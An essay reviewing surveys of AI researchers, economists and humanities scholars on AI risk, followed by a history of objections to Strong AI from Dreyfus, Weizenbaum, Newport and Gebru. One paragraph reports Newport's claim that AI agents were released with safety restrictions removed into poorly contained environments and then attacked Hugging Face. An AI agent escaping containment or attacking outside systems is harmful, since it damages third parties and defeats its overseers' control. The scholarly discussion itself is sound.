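The survey by Grace and colleagues is often called the AI Impacts survey, after the Berkeley research group that ran it. Its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute about its methods matters for every later survey. O'Donovan and colleagues add to the objections from Dietterich and Mitchell, arguing that the survey treated AI researchers as if their expertise made them especially able to predict the future. They say that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how their views vary, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

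The survey's own results give some support to the first of these criticisms. Grace and colleagues asked separate questions about tasks and occupations. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption, but they did not give full automation of every occupation a 50% chance until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job.

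The forecasts also changed quickly. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 13 years later than in the 2023 survey, and the date for all occupations was 48 years later. Respondents may have changed their forecasts partly because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But if a change of wording can move a date by 69 years, the forecasts are rough impressions, and the respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction are probably no more reliable.

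Grace and colleagues checked for selection bias by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Within each group, however, people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The check could not detect this because the opinions of non-respondents are unknown. The UCL survey has the same weakness, and its response rate was low.

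The criticism about focus applies to both sides. AI Impacts chose to ask about extinction. The UCL team, which studies science and its place in society, chose to compare researchers' views with public concerns about everyday harms. It describes existential risks as speculative. Each survey gives the most detail on the dangers its designers wanted to learn about, though this doesn't make the answers false.

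### Researchers in companies and universities

A small interview study shows a sharper division within the profession. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The other five came from startups, other technology companies and nonprofits. The interviews covered recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion that might follow, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly until the process no longer needs people.

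Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or regulate it. In six, they raised the concentration of power, since the first company or country to automate its research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

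The 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on recursive self-improvement, related conference workshops, or recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who have written about a danger are more likely to think it important. The interviewees also spent most of an hour discussing the danger, whereas the UCL respondents had to think of a worry unprompted.

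The interviews are useful because they show the reasoning behind people's answers. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. One of them argued that a model that is very good at coding is already almost able to do AI research. University researchers more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

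The division was not complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than an explosion. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. All but five rated automation among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least four of the nine university researchers did.

The interviewees explained the division in different ways. Lab researchers said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, and that they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. If this explains the division, university researchers are too far from the labs' work to judge AI well. A university researcher said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being taken for a crackpot. Some interviewees thought that believers in AGI move to the labs. Others thought that companies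 exaggerate to please investors, in which case the labs' confidence is partly salesmanship.

The UCL survey found much smaller differences between sectors. Researchers in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, but Karanam reports that similar shares of university and industry researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Both studies can be right, because the UCL survey may have included few industry researchers from frontier labs. The most important comparison may therefore be between a few frontier labs and everyone else, including most of the AI industry.

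The difference in views may also be partly geographic. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there rarely take the intelligence explosion seriously and that Chinese AI companies mainly want useful products. Interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a handful of people, but it is a reason not to assume that AI researchers in general share Silicon Valley's views.

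Even those who saw automated research as an urgent danger disagreed about stopping it. Field and colleagues found opinion split on red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Some thought that any limit precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a test, would miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Others doubted that anyone could check whether companies and countries were complying. One former lab researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is at least hard to argue with.

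Almost all the interviewees preferred measures that would let outsiders see what the labs are doing, such as compulsory reports on how much of their research AI already performs. Part of the reason was that many expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves, to protect their lead or save computing power. Field and colleagues say in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected this, but in their detailed results they count half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, sorted the answers behind the detailed count, and one person did the rest of the classification, so small differences in these numbers mean little.

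Support inside the labs for at least being able to slow AI development has since become more visible. By August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Field's newsletter, The Attack Surface.

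## What surveys of humanities and social science scholars show

Researchers have almost never asked scholars in the humanities and social sciences whether anyone should build Strong AI. For all but the 55 who answered the 2021 Chinese survey, we can only infer their views from answers to other questions, such as when machines will match people, whether the result will be good for humanity, or how AI will affect economic growth.

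In the surveys that come closest to comparing the two groups directly, several professions answered the same question, so differences in wording cannot explain differences in their answers. Surveys of a single field can show what its members expect and fear, but not whether engineers are less afraid. Polls about AI tools are the least relevant, because people's opinions of chatbots reveal little about their opinions of Strong AI.

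### Theorists and engineers in 2012 and 2013

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups. One group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as mostly theory-minded, mostly not doing technical work, and often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The other groups were participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

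Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be developed, meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a less demanding standard than Strong AI. Assuming such a machine would exist, respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table combines the two good outcomes into one figure and the two bad outcomes into another, and leaves out the neutral one.

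| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Existential catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 60% | 21% | 8% |

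The theorists and the most cited authors expected strong AI at almost the same time, but the theorists thought a bad outcome much more likely. They also thought superintelligence more likely to follow within 30 years, with a median estimate of 60%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors.

Participants in the AGI conferences do not fit the apparent divide between humanists and engineers. They wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work, yet they gave existential catastrophe the highest probability of any group. Müller and Bostrom class them with the theorists as a "theoretical" group. The people most inclined to expect disaster may have been those who attend conferences about the future of AI. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, so these respondents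 also knew who was conducting the survey.

The theorists' answers also cannot be read as philosophers' answers. Even if all 20 philosophers in the survey had attended the Thessaloniki conference, they would have made up less than half of the theorists.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki whose book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the ambitions of AI research, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time", since all work in AI had failed and talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If others who shared his view also stayed away, the survey understates how many theorists rejected its premise. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, too few to show whether this had happened. Dreyfus objected that Strong AI was not coming, so with more respondents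 like him the survey would have shown more doubt about whether it is possible, but not necessarily more opposition to building it.

Müller and Bostrom came closest to asking whether anyone should build such a machine when they asked about outcomes, and the theorists' answers could support either conclusion. On average, the theorists gave a 17% chance to an extremely good outcome and 18% to an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the best future is good would see these odds as a reason to stop, but someone who gives the two extremes equal weight might go ahead because the theorists thought a milder good outcome (24%) was more likely than a milder bad one (17%).

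The answers are also old. When respondents picked the research approaches they thought most likely to lead to such a machine, more chose cognitive science (48%) than artificial neural networks (40%), the technique behind today's leading models. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and projections based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. A theorist who in 2012 expected the machine in 2048 could assume people had more than three decades to prepare, which would have made a good outcome seem more likely.

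### Experts on digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The panel included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that someone will have created a digital mind by 2040 was 50%. The median was 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. The academics were more sceptical than the AI experts, but each group had about 20 people, so a few different participants could have changed that result. The academic group also included scientists and social scientists, so its median does not show what philosophers alone believe.

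Participants also guessed the median answer of their own group. The academics guessed 33% on average, close to the actual 35%. The AI experts guessed 32%, which was 18 points too low and close to the academics' actual median. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may keep people from admitting that they expect digital minds soon, or that the survey attracted unusually confident people. One participant thought social scientists would be too sceptical about digital minds, given how they generally think about AGI, but expected the less sceptical among them to be more likely to take part. If they were, the 35% is too high and the real gap between the professions is wider.

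Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey of AI researchers with a contrasting result. Dreksler, Caviola and others found that AI researchers and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, so technical training made no visible difference.

Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, which is closer to the question of whether to build strong AI than what most surveys ask. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly towards good. Supporters wanted time to prepare and thought a moratorium might also help AI safety. Opponents feared that it would delay safety measures, or that someone would create the first digital minds later, when more was at stake.

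But a moratorium on digital minds would not necessarily cover Strong AI. Most of the panel (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so they could imagine a machine with human-level abilities and no experiences. A philosopher might support the moratorium because she fears creating beings that suffer, but not object to an AGI that feels nothing. Another might oppose the moratorium and still want to stop AGI because it could harm people.

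### Economists

Economists are social scientists, but most of the questions researchers ask them about AI concern growth, jobs and inequality, and their answers don't show what historians or philosophers think. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate prediction records) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took participants eight hours on average.

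Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which comes close to Strong AI.

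On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18% and superforecasters gave it 13%, and every group thought it the least likely. Opinions varied far more within groups than between them, so whether someone is an economist or an AI expert is a poor guide to how fast they expect AI to improve. Among the AI experts (the company employees and policy researchers together), a quarter gave the slow scenario less than about 17% and another quarter more than 60%. These forecasts may already be dated, given how much software work AI now does.

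The professions differed more on how very capable AI would affect the economy. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. The economy would double in about 20 years at the economists' rate and in about 13 years at the AI experts' rate.

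In the same scenario, however, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Experts attributed about half of this fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would exist. So an economist who doubts that AI will transform the economy may still accept that it will be able to do what its makers promise. She may think that companies will take decades to adopt it, or that a shortage of something else, such as energy, will hold growth back.

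An economist who expects modest growth and millions of lost jobs might support or oppose building Strong AI. She has less to hope for than an engineer who expects an economic boom, but she may also see less to fear, since the changes she predicts have happened before. Karger and colleagues compare them with the fast growth after the Second World War and with the size of the labour force before women entered it in large numbers.

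Economists' policy views concern how to adapt to AI after it arrives. About 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported retraining as well as broad measures like a basic income and a job guarantee. Support for retraining doesn't show whether an economist wants Strong AI to be developed, or how soon.

The survey's length made some weaknesses in the sample hard to avoid. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 (3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this. Only two of the 69 came from the team's list of well-known economists. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading American economists, has asked whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next ten years. According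 to Karger and colleagues, those economists mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### Foreign policy and risk specialists

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how AI would affect the global order by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that the experts were deeply pessimistic about governments. More than 80% expected the rules on AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that national regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. Over 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

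Almost 70% of the experts also thought that frontier labs would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. The experts' main concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic decline and labs gaining control over the governments meant to oversee them. About 46% thought that only a few actors would be able to build the most capable AI, while 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

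Brandt and Segal report no question about whether anyone should build Strong AI, and the experts' pessimism does not show how they would have answered. Someone who thinks governments will fail to control AI might want companies to stop building it, or might conclude that governments would also fail to enforce a ban. The 54% who expect the technology to spread have a particular reason to doubt that a ban would work, though they might also think one is more necessary.

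"Foreign policy experts" is also a looser category than "political scientists". It can include former diplomats and think-tank analysts as well as professors, so the survey is at best a rough guide to academic opinion.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of fields. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated how likely various levels of harm were by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

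If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Their estimates were highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21%) and the concentration of power (18%). With practical, affordable safety measures, their estimates remained above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment.

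Humanities and social science scholars were among the participants. One contributor is in the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria, and another is at an institute for law and technology at Tilburg. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel by region, employer, gender and area of expertise but not by academic discipline, so the published results don't show whether the philosophers and lawyers were more worried than the engineers.

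The study's design would complicate such a comparison anyway. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. The severity ranking is therefore based on partly different groups of people for different risks. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, they spread their votes widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the concentration of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%.

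Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They also cite research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier project of the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 21.5% in the Delphi study, where a large enough financial loss counted as a catastrophe.

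The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' survey were also the most sceptical about rapid progress, though by a small margin, and the seven forecasters on Caviola and Saad's panel gave by far the lowest odds of digital minds. General forecasters may therefore disagree with specialists of every kind more than academics outside AI disagree with AI researchers. If so, a survey that compares only engineers with humanists could miss the larger disagreement.

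### Opinions about AI tools

Most academics have either used an AI tool or decided not to, so pollsters can ask about these tools without first defining a hypothetical system. In June 2026 Nature published a poll of 1,907 researchers in 75 countries. About 48% felt negative towards AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral. When asked about using tools such as large language models to analyse data and scientific literature, 63% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

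These figures combine researchers from all fields, so they do not show whether sociologists were more negative than physicists. The respondents also chose to take part after seeing the poll on Nature's website, on social media or in its newsletter. A study by OpenAI shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, in seven fields that included no humanities or social sciences. Of those who answered, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In Nature's poll, only 23% thought that AI tools were having a positive impact on research. The questions also differed, since OpenAI's was about the future and Nature's was about the present.

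Even a perfect sample would leave the main problem, which is that people who dislike current AI tools may be for or against developing Strong AI. Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate in Brisbane, told Nature that a language model he had used to extract data from articles made mistakes. A machine that matched people in every respect would presumably do better. A history lecturer who dislikes chatbots because her students no longer learn to write would have more to complain about as the machines improved, but a pollster would record both responses as negative.

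Approval of AI tools is an equally poor guide to views on Strong AI. Nature found that models designed for particular scientific tasks tended to be more popular than general-purpose ones. A biologist could want many more specialized models and still hope that nobody builds Strong AI. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* build general-purpose models but want the option of slowing down.

People's use of AI tools also doesn't show whether they think AI should be developed. About 66% of the respondents to Nature's poll used AI at least once a month and 48% felt negative towards it, so at least 14% did both. Nearly 60% felt that they would be left behind if they did not use AI in their work, so some researchers who use it every day may wish that nobody had it.

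Social scientists appear to judge AI-generated research ideas more harshly than other researchers do. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports an experiment in which 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Senior social scientists gave the harshest ratings. Evans thinks they had good reason, because the models did worst in fields with many competing approaches, where a good idea depends on context and on theories that keep changing. The ratings measure what these scholars thought of particular ideas, not of the long-term goal of AI research, and better ideas might have earned better ratings.

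For *The Digital Humanities Unveiled* (2014), the art historian Emily Spratt and the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal conducted a small survey of art history and computer science departments at five American universities, receiving answers from 59 art historians and 16 computer scientists. More than half of the art historians rejected the idea that AI in the humanities was the start of a positive change in academia, while the overwhelming majority of the computer scientists accepted it. Respondents could not choose a neutral answer, which probably made the two groups look further apart than they were. Most people in both groups liked the idea of working together.

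The disagreement was partly about what computers could do. The overwhelming majority of the art historians thought that a computer could not analyse the beauty, style, date or influence of art. According to Spratt and Elgammal, programs could already group paintings by style and estimate their dates, and most of the art historians did not know this. Better information might have changed some of their answers, but it might also have alarmed them.

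Other objections had nothing to do with the quality of the software. One art historian saw no reason to entrust a life's work to a computer only to be "made irrelevant". That worry would grow with better software, and it applies more strongly to Strong AI, which could do the work of scholars in every field. Spratt and Elgammal describe the art historians' reaction as territorial, but the survey does not show how many of them shared this fear. It also cannot show how the two professions would have answered a question about Strong AI, because it included only 16 computer scientists and its questions were about paintings rather than general intelligence.

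## Objections to making Strong AI a goal

Most of the art historians in Spratt and Elgammal's survey thought that a computer could not do the work of their field, and one dreaded the possibility that it could. Philosophers and computer scientists have raised both objections to the larger goals of AI since the 1960s. Others object that the goal of Strong AI serves the people who set it, or that the machines might suffer. None of these objections depends on people losing control of Strong AI.

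Some objections imply that nobody should ever build Strong AI. Others imply only that nobody should build it yet, that the companies now trying should not be the ones to do it, or that engineers should build something else. Several of the best-known objectors are computer scientists.

### Whether a digital computer could do it

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one of the first detailed cases that AI research would not reach its goal. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, began with predictions that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had made in 1957. Simon expected a computer to become world chess champion and to prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Eight years later, no program could play even amateur chess, and the one Simon had written with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a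 ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that research on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had also run into unexpected difficulty after quick early success.

Dreyfus objected that digital computers cannot do three things that people do. A chess player senses which part of the board deserves attention without checking every square. People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they can tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus developed his argument about ambiguity most fully.

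Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to recognise when a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, whether capturing it would expose a check, who is ahead and who is attacking. Some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. The programmer can remove the circularity by having the program ignore part of the position, but then it plays crudely. A human player avoids the problem by making her idea of danger only as exact as the next move requires.

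Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds according to how far they depend on these human abilities.

| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |
| Simple formal systems | Checkers, elementary logic | Success |
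| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, advanced mathematical proof | Very limited success |

He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He did not rule out intelligent machines, but he thought that everyday activities would require an entirely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. Until then, he wanted engineers to build machines that do the calculating while people supply the judgement.

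Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus also taught, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert argued that the way thinking feels shows very little about how a machine must work, just as a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate cells in her retina. He added that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus.

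Papert was less troubled by Dreyfus's conclusion than by the humanists who praised the paper because they liked that conclusion. He sympathised with their fear that computers threatened their values and self-image, but he thought it cowardly to respond with assurances that computers could advance no further. Much of the later history supports him. If a scholar's real objection is that machines should not do something, she can no longer defend it by arguing that they cannot once they are able to.

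A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best go players in 2016. Language models now translate ordinary prose and answer riddles, which Dreyfus had said digital computers could not do. He was closer to the truth about method when he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities and whose single components have no simple, easily described function. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's models, although they run as programs on ordinary digital machines. Researchers succeeded with language by letting networks learn from examples, with very little help from better definitions.

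### Whether anyone can build superintelligence

Today's sceptics mostly accept what computers can already do but doubt that anyone can get from there to superintelligence. One of them is the computer scientist Cal Newport, an exception to the pattern in which technical people favour strong AI and humanists oppose it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) responds to Anthropic employees who had written that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. The labs answer that their models will design better models, which Newport regards as a way of discussing science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

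Newport thinks that trying to build superintelligence does damage even if superintelligence is impossible. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about whom they hurt along the way. His example is a series of attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which he blames on OpenAI's experiments with software agents. By his account, OpenAI gave the agents dangerous abilities, removed restrictions and released them into poorly contained environments because it wanted to do better on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one gets through without a crash.

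Newport starts from the claim that Strong AI cannot be built, and concludes that the current labs should not be the ones to pursue it and that developers should build something else. He wants outsiders to intervene because he has given up on the labs reforming themselves. He also wants AI research to continue, and points out that the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars have little to do with language models. His remedy of useful products and ordinary safety precautions suits the harm he expects, mostly damage to computer systems, but it is much too weak if he is wrong about what the labs can build.

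The results of 2026 count against his confidence. The philosopher Dan Williams lists several in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He reports that the length of software task AI can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Yearly growth has therefore risen from a little over threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. AI systems have also found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Simon had hoped for an important new theorem by 1967. In 2026, AI systems solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

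Dreyfus expected machines to make little headway in advanced proof, and these results show that he drew the boundary in the wrong place, but not that superintelligence is close. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system working in mathematics can tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. A judge or a head teacher rarely gets such clear feedback on a decision. The figures for software also count a task as within reach when the AI fails at it half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

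Williams reports that the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI itself. This falls well short of an intelligence explosion, but it is evidence from one company that AI can speed up AI research, an idea Newport treats as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

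### Tasks that people should keep for themselves

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. He thought it a gimmick. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts this story, which Weizenbaum told for the rest of his life. Some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

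*The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (Loeb, 2021) emphasises that Weizenbaum cared less about whether computers could do certain things than about whether they should. In a well-known sentence, he argued against giving computers "tasks that demand wisdom" for as long as nobody knew how to make them wise. That objection applies only until computers can be made wise, but his deeper argument has no time limit. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from someone who was once a child, so its intelligence, however great, will always be alien in some human affairs. He concluded that computers should never be given tasks in those areas.

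John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, circulated a draft of a hostile review. Weizenbaum answered it in April with *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), and two days later McCarthy wrote *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). The exchange is bad-tempered, but it shows where two computer scientists with much the same technical knowledge disagreed.

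McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closest on how powerful computers might become. McCarthy had taken Weizenbaum's book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum cited a page where he had written that he saw no limit, in principle, to a computer's intelligence. He was claiming that this intelligence would be alien to human life. McCarthy replied that people who are both deaf and blind also have very different experience from most, yet come to understand the world much as others do. This shows that a mind can do without much sensory information. But deaf-blind people have human bodies, get hungry and grow up among relatives, experiences Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack.

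McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed more sharply about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting the connections of a patient's frontal lobes also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He argued that patients who confided in a machine would learn to think of themselves as objects, and that this would harm the whole culture. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys someone's personality should not count as a cure. He thought doctors needed no special moral rule for machines, since they could test a program as they would a drug, for whether it works and for its side effects.

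A clinical trial would detect many of the harms Weizenbaum feared, such as patients becoming more isolated, but it could not detect a gradual change in what everyone, including people who have never used the program, thinks a human being is. Weizenbaum offered no way to detect such a change either, so this fear is hard to refute and hard to act on.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum moved a little closer on the value of science. McCarthy had called it the main source of knowledge, and Weizenbaum asked whether science had told him who his father was. McCarthy admitted the mistake and narrowed his claim to science being the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, then said he was not satisfied with that wording either. Weizenbaum had also likened McCarthy's "new left" label for the book's politics to the older insults "pinko" and "commie". McCarthy said he would leave the label out unless he found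 a clearer way to make the point. They remained far apart on the US Defense Department, which paid for much AI research. Weizenbaum believed the government would use speech recognition to listen in on people, while McCarthy thought the country suffered when scientists kept their distance from defence.

Weizenbaum regarded some AI research as obscene. McCarthy's best response was to ask what the word meant and what rule a graduate student could follow to be sure of avoiding such research. He worried that such language would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. Weizenbaum had not asked for that power. He held that people need no experts to tell them what is right, and he urged scientists to learn to say no. If that is the whole remedy, though, it works only if no one else agrees to do the research.

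Some scientists who knew the field did not side with McCarthy. His Stanford colleague Buchanan (1976) and the Stanford geneticist Lederberg each wrote a *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan thought that even readers who were not alarmed could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria, and Lederberg found in it a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

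The argument about therapy is no longer hypothetical. The New Republic recounts that after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, the company's head of safety described an emotional conversation with it and wondered whether therapy, which she had never tried, was like this. Scholars still defend Weizenbaum's position, which *The Limits of Computation* presents as a moral limit on where people should use computers, based on how computers affect people's sense of their place in the world. The most persuasive reply today might come from a patient who cannot afford a human therapist. She may reasonably prefer a machine to nobody, and may resent a professor's concern about how it affects her view of herself.

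Weizenbaum's argument is compatible with building a machine that could act as a therapist or a judge, as long as nobody uses it as one. With Strong AI, people would find it difficult to resist using it that way. A court with a ten-year backlog could use a tireless, cheaper judge, and each delayed case would be a reason to do so. Someone who shares Weizenbaum's worry therefore has a reason to object to making Strong AI a goal.

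### Whose goal it is

Weizenbaum accused his colleagues of serving the military, which paid for their research. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a similar accusation against the people who finance and build AI today. Gebru runs the research institute DAIR, whose page *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines how AGI became a dominant goal. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements and schools of thought, including transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, the view that the distant future has great moral weight.

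Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the AGI project to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to breed better people. They argue that the movement's racism, classism and contempt for disabled people survive among those who want AGI. They say this leads to AI that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They ask researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety procedures for a system when they know what it is for.

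Gebru also studies the poorly paid workers the industry depends on, many of them in the Global South. She told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that some in the industry encourage this to hide what is going on. Her complaint is about the goal as well as wages, because a company that says it is creating a new mind draws attention away from the people who label its data.

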